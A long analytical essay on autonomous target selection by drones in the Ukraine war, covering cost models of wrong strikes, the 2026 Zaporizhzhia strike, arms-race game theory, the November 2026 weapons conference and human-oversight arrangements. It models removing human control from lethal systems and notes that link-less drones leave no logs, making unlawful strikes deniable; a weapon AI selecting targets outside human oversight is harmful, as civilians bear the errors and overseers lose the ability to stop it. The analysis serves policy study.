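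Finishing the strike preserves human judgement only if a person used judgement in choosing the target. CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs drones remotely. If such software picked the truck and the pilot approved it without looking, the drone would be carrying out the software's decision.

On the earlier, cautious price estimates, a drone that loses its link but finishes a strike on a target its pilot chose costs about $330 less per target destroyed than one that gives up. Keeping the choice of target with the pilot costs at most $250 more per target destroyed than letting the drone choose, provided that pilots can lock on in 60 per cent of sorties. Where jamming almost always comes before lock-on, drones that can only attack targets their pilots have locked on to destroy almost nothing, and the force has to pay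 for a protected link or let those targets go.

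## Counting the cost of wrong strikes

The savings from letting a drone choose its own target leave out what happens when it chooses wrongly. Suppose autonomous selection saves *s* dollars per strike and raises the chance of a wrong strike by *e*, and each wrong strike costs *c* dollars. Autonomous selection then pays only if

e × c < s, or e < s / c

Suppose autonomous selection saves $300 per target, slightly more than the $250 in the cautious price estimate. If a wrong strike costs $10,000, perhaps because the drone wrecks one of the force's own vans, autonomous selection still saves money overall as long as it adds fewer than 3 wrong strikes per 100 targets. If a wrong strike costs $1 million, the limit is 3 per 10,000. Under dense jamming, where the alternative is an expensive fibre-optic drone, the saving could reach about $1,900, which raises the limits to 19 per 100 and 19 per 10,000.

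These limits apply only to mistakes beyond those pilots already make. If pilots hit the wrong thing in 2 per cent of strikes, the force could accept software that does so in 5 per cent at the $10,000 price. If software made fewer mistakes than pilots, *e* would be negative and there would be no added mistakes to weigh against the saving.

A force also has to add up the costs of different kinds of mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that software hits one extra friendly vehicle in every 1,000 strikes, at $100,000 each, and causes one extra death in every 5,000, at $1 million each. The vehicles then cost $100 per strike and the deaths, though rarer, cost $200, which together cancel the whole saving.

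The formula predicts how a force would act if it considered only costs, not whether those acts would be legal. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians however much money they save.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The best-documented deaths from a drone that apparently chose its own target happened in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. In the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) describes how a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, came down towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, whom The Insider names as Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

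Ukrainian officers and drone experts told Kramer that Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, the drone itself chose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

The evidence that no person made the final choice comes from wreckage and radio monitoring. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator. The drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, and none was transmitting. As with the V2U, missing antennas alone would prove little, but Ukrainian officials said they could read the data on the drone's computer, and that it showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

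Nearly all of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones that had failed to explode, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal one does not appear in the article. The computer's manufacturer confirmed its product from photographs. This means the drones could have run recognition software, but it does not establish what the software did that day. Bondar, the CSIS researcher, told Kramer that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Probably no person chose the final target, though no outside investigator appears to have examined the fatal drone.

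The drone failed to get round a building on the way to a civilian site that people had chosen. It doesn't seem to have mistaken a person for a propane tank, so the strike is weaker evidence of mistaken identity than the headlines suggest. A piloted drone sent to the same place might have killed the same people. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its experimental drones at pumps and tanks at petrol stations, as well as at military recruitment centres.

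Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true of the tanks, but the operators also selected an address. Autonomy removed the last chance to stop the strike. Bubynets was running away as the drone came down, and nobody who could have steered it elsewhere was watching, though a pilot who had agreed to attack a petrol station might not have done so.

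### The Ukrainian test of 2024

The evidence is weaker for the other case, the reported attack by ten unsupervised Ukrainian drones near Chasiv Yar in 2024. In June 2026, the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about the one-off mission. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) relays his account. Nobody had a connection to the drones or could see their video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Crews later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had killed "a couple of soldiers" and hit a truck.

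This account comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who makes drones for a living, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Even if he is entirely honest, the crews inferred the deaths from what they found afterwards, and in a heavily shelled area something else could have caused some of them. If each loss took one drone, about seven of the ten drones hit nothing that anyone recorded. They may have crashed into trees or hit something the crews didn't find.

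One academic who spoke to New Scientist concluded that the test must have shown that armies fight better with people in the loop. That would explain why Ukraine didn't repeat the test, but so would its ban on drones that attack people without human control in the final stage. Officials at the same press event said the government was discussing with companies whether to loosen the ban. Fedorov, the former defence minister, said Ukraine has since tested drones in occupied Crimea that select their own targets. Meduza knew of no deaths from those tests.

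Even if all ten drones in the 2024 test had struck and none had hit a wrong target, the true rate of wrong strikes could still have been as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

More missions of this kind wouldn't necessarily give better figures. Small Wars Journal warns that weapons without a link to an operator may leave no operator logs or video, which makes unlawful strikes harder to verify and easier to deny. A lack of reported mistakes is therefore much weaker evidence of accuracy for these drones than for piloted ones, whose crews can usually keep the recording.

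### Decoys and lookalikes

Neither army seems to have published how often machine recognition leads a drone to hit a decoy or a vehicle on its own side. Laboratory tests give some idea of how hard the task is.

*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available recognition software on 3,316 video frames from military sites in France and Norway. It scored the programs by average precision, which is high only if a program finds most of the objects and raises few false alarms. The best came close to 30 per cent on both aerial and ground footage, and all of them struggled with small objects seen from the air.

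This isn't the error rate of a real weapon. None of the programs had trained on the researchers' military footage, and Liezenga and colleagues conclude that such training is still crucial, so an army's own software should do better. But the test was too easy in one respect. It grouped cars, buses and tanks into a single class called "vehicle", so mistaking a family car for a tank didn't count as an error.

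Camouflage also makes vehicles harder to identify. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) tested software trained on pictures of 15 types of military vehicle in plain view. Its performance fell substantially when the vehicles were under branches, nets or special covers. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the software could find the vehicles easily but had trouble telling similar types apart. The camouflaged vehicles included the Russian T-90 tank and several Western types that Ukraine uses, so some of these mistakes would mean attacking one's own side on a battlefield.

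Adding artificial camouflage to the training pictures raised the score by about 20 points for branches and 14 for nets, but only about 4 for the special covers. Software can clearly improve, but a new kind of cover could lower the score again. Even software that never confused two vehicle models would sometimes mistake one side's vehicles for the other's, because both armies drive many of the same Soviet designs.

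Attacking a decoy rarely hurts anyone, so the main cost is the wasted drone, but this can still cancel the saving from autonomous selection. In the cautious estimate, a target cost $1,000 when a pilot chose it and $750 when the drone did. If half of the apparent targets are decoys, a drone that can't recognise them costs $1,500 per real target. A pilot who recognises half of the decoys, and flies on to something else, attacks 25 decoys for every 50 real targets, which also costs $1,500 per real target. If the pilot recognises more than half, keeping the pilot is cheaper. If the pilot can't recognise any, the drone is cheaper, at $1,500 against $2,000.

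### The same software in a field and in a town

How often a weapon hits the wrong thing depends on its surroundings as well as its software. Suppose the software attacks a share *h* of the military vehicles it sees, and mistakes a share *f* of civilian vehicles for military ones. If it sees *M* military and *C* civilian vehicles, then

share of strikes that are wrong = fC / (fC + hM)

The table assumes the same software throughout, with *h* at 90 per cent and *f* at 1 per cent. The mixtures of vehicles are invented, and the last two columns assume that a pilot would have made none of these mistakes.

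| Place | Civilian vehicles per 100 | Wrong strikes | Cost per strike if a mistake costs $10,000 | Cost per strike if a mistake costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emptied belt at the front | 1 | 0.01% | $1 | $112 |
| Supply road | 50 | 1.1% | $110 | about $11,000 |
| Town | 98 | 35% | about $3,500 | about $353,000 |

With a saving of $300 per strike, autonomous selection pays in the emptied belt at either assumed cost of a mistake. On the supply road it pays only if a mistake costs $10,000, and in the town it pays at neither cost. When real targets are rare, even a small rate of false alarms produces a large share of the strikes, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. With the same software, this drone's strikes are about 3,000 times as likely to be wrong in the town as in the belt.

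A manufacturer's accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of where the test took place. An army could reasonably approve a weapon after months of good results at the front and then get terrible results 50 kilometres further on.

The table also understates the danger in the emptied belt because it leaves out the force's own troops. Few civilians drive there, but friendly vehicles do, and the same formula can be applied to them. If 10 of every 100 vehicles in view were friendly and the software mistook 5 per cent of those for enemy vehicles, about 0.6 per cent of strikes would hit friendly vehicles. At $1 million each, those mistakes would cost an average of about $6,000 per strike.

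### Who pays for a mistake

A force counts the drones it loses and its own dead as losses, but not the civilians its drones kill on the enemy's side. When a drone kills one of the force's own soldiers, the force loses a trained person and has to find another.

Suppose every death costs $1 million, whoever dies. The force bears the whole cost of killing one of its own soldiers. If it bears only 1 per cent of the cost of killing an enemy civilian, perhaps through lost foreign support, that death costs it $10,000. To save $300 per strike, the force would tolerate an added error rate of 0.03 per cent when the mistakes kill its own soldiers and 3 per cent when they kill enemy civilians. If it bears none of the cost of civilian deaths, it would tolerate any rate of them.

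Cost pressure alone therefore protects a force's own troops but not civilians. It can even put civilians in more danger, because the easiest way to avoid friendly fire is to send self-targeting drones well behind the enemy's front line, where there are no friendly soldiers and far more civilian traffic.

The Zaporizhzhia strike fits this pattern, since it killed three people in Ukraine and Russia lost only a cheap drone. Ukraine probably suffers more from its own mistakes than Russia does, because many of the civilians at risk are Ukrainian citizens and Ukraine depends on allies whose voters may object to civilian deaths. But these consequences arrive late and indirectly, and the commander who chooses a weapon may never see them.

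Courts could in principle make forces pay the rest. Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that present law does so, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander is unlikely to be prosecuted when a weapon unforeseeably kills someone and nobody sees it happen. The article proposes enforceable duties for states and liability for the companies that build the weapons. Compensation of $1 million for every death would bring the limit back to 0.03 per cent if someone could prove whose drone was responsible, but that would often be impossible without logs or video.

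### When people are the ones who err

Human pilots also hit the wrong targets. They get tired and frightened, and often have only seconds to interpret a poor picture. Some attack civilians on purpose, as Russian crews have done in the "human safari". The Institute for the Study of War says one possible benefit of AI drones is reducing human limitations in identifying targets.

Kramer reports that some experts go further and argue that armies should one day have to put AI in their weapons. Bombs and shells can't detect what they are about to hit, while a weapon with a camera can at least make a decision before it strikes. This is a good argument for replacing a barrage on a village with drones that look for tanks. But jamming and crew losses mostly push armies to replace pilots, and there the argument is poor because a pilot can already see the village.

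Some experimental evidence suggests that software can reduce mistakes. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019) tested people who searched images for armed individuals, with and without recognition software. With the software, they wrongly marked fewer unarmed people as targets. The software did less to stop them from looking straight at an armed person and judging them harmless, with no improvement in one group and a borderline improvement in the other. People always made the final decision, so the experiment supports giving them better tools more than it supports removing them from the decision.

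If software did make fewer false alarms than people, the benefit would be greatest in towns. Suppose a tired pilot has the 1 per cent false-alarm rate used in the table, and the software has half that rate. In the town, the share of strikes that are wrong would fall from 35 per cent to 21 per cent. That would save many lives, but a weapon that is wrong in about one strike out of five should still not be used in a town.

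A force could prevent more wrong strikes by giving both the pilot and the software a veto. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the eight combinations of what is really there, what the operator detects and what the machine detects. With both vetoes, the weapon attacks a protected object only when the operator and the machine are both wrong. If each mistakes 2 per cent of protected objects for targets, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve a strike on only 0.04 per cent of those objects.

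The mistakes probably aren't independent, because people tend to trust the software. If the operator accepts half of the software's errors, the rate is 1 per cent. Giving both a veto also lets more real targets escape. If the operator and the software each wrongly spare 10 per cent of them, together they spare up to 20 per cent.

When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the operator can no longer veto a strike. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) considers a drone that normally identifies targets using its own software, a human operator and separate intelligence. If it loses contact and has only its software to rely on, it may no longer have sufficient grounds to attack, even if its identification is correct, and may have to withdraw.

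### The figures nobody has

To find out whether software or pilots make more mistakes, an army would have to record what each strike hit, whether a person or software chose the target, and how many civilians and friendly troops were nearby. Reviewers who don't know which chose the target should then judge the result. Without the counts of people nearby, the comparison would be worthless, because armies would probably use self-targeting drones first in the emptied belt, where almost any software would appear to make few mistakes.

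The more weight an army gives to a wrong strike, the more strikes it needs to show that a weapon's error rate is low enough. If 100 strikes produce no wrong ones, the true rate is probably below 3 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.03 per cent takes about 10,000 strikes without a mistake. Comparing software with pilots takes even more. If pilots hit the wrong thing in 0.1 per cent of strikes, an army would need about 200,000 strikes by pilots and another 200,000 by software to have a good chance of noticing that software adds 0.03 percentage points. Ukraine was using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so it could collect the data on pilots within months. Collecting the data on software in combat would mean launching hundreds of thousands of self-targeting weapons before anyone knew whether they were safe enough to use.

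An army could learn much of this during ordinary piloted flights by running the recognition software with no control over the weapon, recording what it would have attacked, and checking those choices against the pilot's and against later inspection. This would measure false alarms separately for fields, roads and towns. It would provide less information about drones deep inside jammed areas, because their video doesn't come back. The army would have to send a piloted drone there afterwards to look, as Ukrainian crews reportedly did in 2024, and record the wrong strikes as carefully as the successful ones.

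## Judging whether the enemy's choice forces one's own

A force could find that it loses more from wrong strikes than it gains from autonomous target selection, and still conclude that it has no choice because the enemy will let its weapons choose targets anyway. According to *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an advocacy paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, an arms race is already speeding up the development and use of these weapons. The usual explanation is that each army gains by giving up human control whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if neither had.

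### Two armies, two choices

Suppose both armies start by keeping control, and score that as zero for each. If one of them lets its weapons choose their own targets, five amounts matter:

- *m*, the military advantage it gains over an enemy that keeps control, which the enemy loses
- *k*, what it saves on links and operators
- *w*, what it pays for its own weapons' extra wrong strikes
- *a*, the allied aid it loses
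- *h*, the harm that those wrong strikes do to the other side

If only one army gives up control, it gets m + k − w − a and its enemy gets −m − h. If both give it up, their military advantages cancel and each gets k − w − a − h.

The table uses invented values of m = 10, k = 2, w = 3, a = 0 and h = 6. Each cell gives Army A's result first.

| | B keeps control | B gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps control | 0, 0 | −16, 9 |
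| A gives it up | 9, −16 | −7, −7 |

A gains 9 by giving up control, whether or not B does. If B gives up control, for example, A can improve its result from −16 to −7 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both give up control and each ends up at −7.

The race argument therefore needs two conditions:

m + k > w + a (each side gains by giving up control)

w + a + h > k (both end up worse off)

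This is the prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper mainly about long working hours and the race to develop AI, lists five conditions for such a trap. Two of them match the inequalities above, and Dasdan proves that when both hold, the only stable outcome is that nobody shows restraint. The other three are that there are several independent players, that their choices harm others, and that agreements are hard to enforce.

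### When keeping control is the better reply

Changing the values can reverse the result.

| Change from the first example | Gain from giving up control | Better reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 2 − 3 = 9 | Give it up |
| Wrong strikes cost 13 | 10 + 2 − 13 = −1 | Keep it |
| Good, cheap links cut *m* and *k* to 1 each | 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 | Keep it |
| Allies would withdraw aid worth 10 | 10 + 2 − 3 − 10 = −1 | Keep it |

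Only the wrong strikes that the force itself pays for count towards *w*, so it can be very low behind enemy lines.

Good links reduce both the cost of human control and what an enemy gains by giving it up. Near the front, the fibre-optic drone in the earlier estimate needed only about a fifth more sorties than a drone that chose its own targets, so *m* should be small there. The value of *m* is probably much larger on a supply road 100 kilometres behind the front, where no cable reaches.

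Conditional aid works on Ukraine but not on Russia, which has no comparable donors. It is also harsh, because it works only by making it worse for Ukraine to give up control. If Russia has given up control and Ukraine's allies threaten to withdraw aid worth 10, Ukraine gets −16 by keeping control and −17 by giving it up. Allies who want Ukraine to keep people in charge would do better to pay for it. If they pay the 2 for links and operators, and those links are good enough to cut Russia's advantage from 10 to 1, Ukraine gets −5 by keeping control and −7 by giving it up.

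### Whether the enemy's choice matters

In the first example, an army gains 9 by giving up control, whatever the enemy does. If that is right, the army should give up control even against an enemy that never will, so the enemy's choice is not the reason. Someone who cites the enemy's choice as the reason must think it changes how much the army gains by giving up control.

The enemy's choice could determine an army's own if allies punish the first army to give up control and forgive the second, as they might. If giving up control gains an army 9, but the first to do so loses aid worth 10, an army loses 1 by going first and gains 9 by following. It is then stable for both armies to keep control or for both to give it up, and each army's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and Dasdan notes that one formal model of competition in AI has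 this form for part of its range. Reassurance can lead both armies to keep control in an assurance game. It doesn't help in a prisoner's dilemma, because an army that fully trusts its enemy to keep control still gains 9 by giving it up.

The two sides may also face different payoffs. In Dasdan's example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 0 for cooperating alone. Defecting alone gets the first player 2 and the second player 4. The first player would therefore rather cooperate if the second does, but the second does better by defecting whatever the first does. The first then has to defect too, and both end up with 1.

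Ukraine could be the first player and Russia the second. Ukraine could lose allies and has citizens living behind Russian lines, so it might willingly keep human control of its weapons if Russia did the same. In that case, Russia's choice really would force Ukraine's.

But Russia would probably not end up worse off. Most of the fighting is on Ukrainian land, so Ukrainian civilians suffer from both armies' mistakes. If Russia loses only 1 from its own wrong strikes and 0.5 from Ukraine's, it gets 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when both sides give up control. That is better than the zero it gets when both sides keep control, so Russia would have no reason to bargain. The military advantages might not cancel out either, because Ukraine is shorter of people and might gain more than Russia from weapons that need fewer operators.

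An army can also respond to the enemy's autonomous weapons without copying them. Drones that choose their own targets don't need a link to an operator, so Ukraine's jammers are less effective against them and Ukraine needs more interceptors. Sending its own self-targeting drones down a Russian supply road does little to stop the Russian drones already flying towards Zaporizhzhia.

### The drone war as a case study

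Dasdan uses the war in Ukraine to illustrate the competitive pressure. Forecasters expected Ukraine's drone production to more than double between 2024 and 2025, despite years of international talks on weapons. Each side had an overwhelming incentive to match the other, and nobody could enforce restraint. Jamming then gave both sides a reason to replace the radio link with software. According to one account Dasdan cites, jamming or lack of range defeats about nine in ten strikes by exploding drones.

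Dasdan points out that the drone war can't test whether an agreement to restrain drones would have held, because the two sides had none. Dasdan also doesn't assume that both sides would have preferred a mutual limit, since such a limit may favour one side in a war. The paper calls the drone war an illustration of the pressures and "not … a confirmation of the framework".

The case is even weaker as evidence about human control. Most of those drones had pilots, so the rise in production mainly reflects two armies competing to build more weapons. Optical fibre, Russia's first large-scale answer to jamming, also kept the pilot in charge. Jajcay's team recorded a failure rate much lower than the figure of nine in ten. The war has clearly created strong pressure to get round jamming, but so far most drones have done so with a person still choosing the target.

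### What governments say and what their forces do

Ukraine's defence ministry bans fully autonomous strikes and leaves the final decision to people. Yet UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports that the country has no official policy or framework for autonomous weapons. Both can be true if the ban is an internal rule, which the ministry could change quickly and without a public decision.

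Ukraine's leaders talk as if they expect to change the ban. In 2026 the defence minister said that "the future of warfare belongs to autonomous systems" and that Ukraine had to outperform Russia "in every technological cycle", according to Dasdan. In March the ministry opened its battlefield data to partners for training AI, with the stated aim of making drones more autonomous. President Zelenskyy's warning that AI may soon lead battlefield decisions, the tests of self-targeting drones in Crimea and the talks about loosening the ban also suggest that a change is coming.

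Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". This is a claim about a very large *m*. It would apply to Ukraine even if Russia had a pilot controlling every drone, and it would be much weaker if Ukraine's front became secure.

Russia's practice is closer to its stated policy, mainly because it has promised little. According to Jurist, its diplomats argued in November that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier Russian paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Russia has probably fielded the V2U, and one of its drones apparently chose the object it flew at in the Zaporizhzhia strike. A report cited by Dasdan already looks out of date in its claim that no weapon able to identify, rank and pursue several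 kinds of target by itself had appeared by the end of 2025.

The British armed forces minister whom Carey quotes wanted a human in the loop and also the ability to take the human out "when required". These aims are compatible if Britain would remove the human only in emergencies, such as a mass missile attack on a ship. But an enemy can't see that intention. A drone whose operator is optional looks the same from outside as one with no operator, so Britain's enemies may prepare to face drones with no operator. A government that wants others to keep people in charge weakens its case by building in the option to remove them, although having that option may also deter an enemy from giving up human control first.

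### The November 2026 review conference

States had a chance to agree on limits at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which met in Geneva from 16 November. On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on a treaty. Five voted against (the United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus), and nine abstained, including China. But the convention, unlike the Assembly, works by consensus, so one state can block a decision.

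The table shows what the main proposals asked for and what states adopted. The figures come from the final document and working papers, as reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) identifies the chair as Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer.

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Days of talks |
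|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six other states | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments could apply a non-binding text at once, without ratifying it, and could revise it as technology changed. It also said that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if used properly.

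Russia objected to the process as well as the content. It blocked the agenda on the first day, and its chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Løvold describes how the proposal shrank during the last night from a "framework protocol" to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

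A group of government experts will draft the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the group also works by consensus, Russia or the United States can block that recommendation too. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate", while the Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward". The president's view has some merit, because the group previously had only to list elements of an instrument and now has to write one, but the decision does not restrain either army in Ukraine.

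### How the agreed text treats human control

The conference also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed on in September. These elements cover weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, except when the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and the timing. A drone whose terminal guidance locks on to a truck its pilot chose should therefore fall outside the definition.

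For the weapons they do cover, the elements call for use under responsible human command and control, and responsibility can't pass to the machine. They also call for suitable limits on the type of target and on the duration, area and scale of the operation, a way to stop the weapon where feasible, and measures against automation bias.

A commander could give up per-strike approval and still meet each of these points, for example by sending ten drones into a marked area for 20 minutes with orders to attack tanks, without seeing any of the targets. Under jamming, the commander could also argue that it wasn't feasible to have a way to stop the drones.

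Earlier drafts contained stronger requirements. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, relays a Washington Post report, based on documents and three unnamed sources, about a closed meeting on the last day of the September talks. American and Russian diplomats reportedly got negotiators to delete requirements that the weapons work predictably and reliably, and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

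The report kept some reference to human judgement and control, but states don't agree on what this requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the report on the understanding that such references set no new standard and don't require constant direct control.

### Whether an agreed limit could hold

Two enemies can sometimes keep to a limit without a court to enforce it, if each expects the other to retaliate. Dasdan works out when this is possible in a repeated version of the game. Each side keeps its word until someone detects a breach, after which both give up control for good. Restraint holds if, for each side,

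gain from a breach / loss if both give up control ≤ detection chance × patience / (1 − patience)

Patience is the weight, from 0 to 1, that a belligerent gives the next period relative to this one. In the first example, it gains 9 from a breach and loses 7 from mutual abandonment, so the left side is 9/7, or about 1.3. If each period is a month and patience is 0.9, a monthly detection chance of about 14 per cent is enough to deter a breach. If patience is 0.5, even certain detection is not enough to deter one.

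A long war of attrition should make mutual restraint easier to sustain, because both armies expect to be fighting next month. Restraint is at risk when one side expects to win or collapse within weeks and stops caring about retaliation. Dasdan did not measure patience or the chance of detection in any real case, so the formula only shows what to look for.

Software makes breaches hard to detect, because a crew can set a drone to choose its own targets after an inspector leaves. But an enemy can also look for evidence in the thousands of drones that crash on its territory. Suppose investigators recover one self-targeting drone in 20 in good condition, and can prove that it chose its own targets in half of those cases. Each drone then has a 2.5 per cent chance of exposing the breach. An army that uses five a month has a 12 per cent chance of being caught that month, and one that uses 100 has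 a 92 per cent chance, so a breach large enough to affect the war would be hard to hide.

False alarms may be a bigger problem. A jammed drone that finishes a strike its pilot chose can look just like one that picked the target itself. Dasdan's formula assumes that such mistakes never happen. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each month, an agreement that ended at the first one would last 20 months on average. The two sides would need a way to discuss an incident before retaliating, which would be hard while they are killing each other every day.

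Limits based on what people can see would be easier to check. Two enemies could agree to fly no attack drones without a working receiver, or to keep self-targeting weapons out of named towns. Wreckage would reveal most breaches of the first rule, and anyone could see whether strikes landed in the named towns. An army could still fit a receiver that nobody used, and neither rule would protect civilians on a road outside those towns. The ban on attacking civilians doesn't depend on the enemy's behaviour, so a breach by one side would never entitle the other to accept more civilian deaths.

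Japan's government has argued that rules need the agreement of the countries with advanced weapons to be effective. 日本時事新聞 supports this view, arguing that a protocol would bind only the states that joined it and leave the weapons of Japan's neighbours unregulated. The objection is serious, but a protocol could have some effect on states outside it. If Ukraine's main donors joined and made their aid conditional on following the protocol's rules, Ukraine would risk losing aid if it gave up human control of its weapons. Russia would not face the same pressure, so the donors would have to compensate Ukraine for the disadvantage with communications links, interceptors and money.

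### What blinding lasers and landmines suggest

In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely, and 111 states had joined that protocol by May 2026. The protocol has no inspectors and allows lasers that measure distance or guide weapons, so cheating would be fairly easy. The ban has probably held because an army gains very little by blinding soldiers it could attack in other ways, which means that *m* in the game is close to zero.

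Antipersonnel mines are closer to autonomous weapons. They are cheap, they help a defender who is short of soldiers, and they kill without anyone choosing the victim. Many states kept to the 1997 treaty banning them for decades, even though Russia never joined. *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026) reports that several European states then withdrew over Russian threats. The ban failed first along Russia's border, while members that felt safe kept to it. The treaty doesn't let a state at war complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so a country that fears an invasion has a reason to leave early.

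A limit on autonomous weapons would probably follow the same pattern unless armies gave up little military advantage by accepting it. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, but armies in Ukraine would give up much more under this ban, because infantry are among the drones' main targets. Its other proposal, a ban on weapons whose behaviour users can't predict, looks more like the ban on blinding lasers, since a commander gains little from a weapon that might attack anything, including friendly troops. Yet the September text also leaves out this ban, despite wide support for it.

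## Choosing an oversight arrangement that lasts

The Geneva conference put no limit on either army in Ukraine, so each force still decides for itself how people will control its weapons. Whether a rule written in peacetime survives a long war depends on four tests:

- Does it work when the weapon has lost its link?
- Does it fit the time there is to decide?
- Does it fit the attention of the people who decide?
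- Does it cost little enough that a commander under pressure will keep it?

The tests of link, time and attention come from Carey's case against per-strike approval. Attrition adds a fourth test, which is how much the arrangement costs in the worst week. An extra $500 per target matters far more to a brigade with 20 drones left and a column of armour approaching than to one with drones to spare.

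A rule that let drones attack anything would pass all four tests, so an arrangement must also leave a person with a real decision to make. That decision can come before the last moment. DiNapoli complains that talk of a human "in the loop" ignores people's earlier choices, and several of the arrangements below place the main choice before launch.

### Approving each target

Approval over a protected link, such as an optical fibre, lets a pilot call off the strike at any point before impact. It is the strongest form of control and the most expensive, at about $1,900 more per target than terminal guidance in the earlier estimate. It fails if the fibre runs out, if the target is beyond the fibre's reach, or if more targets appear than the pilots can look at.

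Reviewers' attention is usually the weak point when software proposes the targets. Küsters and Conradie cite a Guardian report that the US military's goal for Maven, its AI targeting system, was 1,000 targeting decisions an hour by 2024, or one every 72 seconds for each person. That implies 20 people working without a break. If reviewers spent five minutes on each target and were busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the same rate would take about 120 people, which a country could spare but a brigade couldn't.

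Küsters and Conradie want to make some of this time compulsory, so that nobody could act on the software's recommendation until a minimum review period had passed. Some moving targets would escape. They argue, however, that the mistakes they describe in Gaza and Iran were not caused by situations too urgent for a review.

A waiting period can't force an operator to think before approving a strike. Firlej and Taeihagh quote an American delegation, which told UN experts that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes would exercise little, if any, judgement.

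Having a pilot choose the target and letting terminal guidance finish the strike is much cheaper. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that "locking on" to a target someone has already defined doesn't by itself make a weapon autonomous. This arrangement fails when jamming cuts the link before lock-on. It also needs a time limit and a fallback rule in case the pilot's decision goes out of date.

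### Limits set before launch

The ICRC would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. It would let the rest attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. Users would have to limit the duration and area of the operation and the number of strikes, and keep the weapon away from civilians and civilian objects. They would also have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off. Where that isn't feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself.

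States have accepted similar rules before. In 1907 they agreed that certain sea mines must become harmless once their users lose control of them. The 2008 ban on cluster munitions exempts some weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

A drone can follow limits on area and time using a stored map and a clock, without a radio link, and staff can set the limits hours before launch. Using both limits reduces the risk to civilians more than using either alone. Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre, and the software attacks 1 per cent of those it sees. A drone that searches four square kilometres for an hour sees about eight of them and has roughly an 8 per cent chance of attacking one. Restricting the search to one square kilometre for 15 minutes cuts the chance to about 0.5 per cent.

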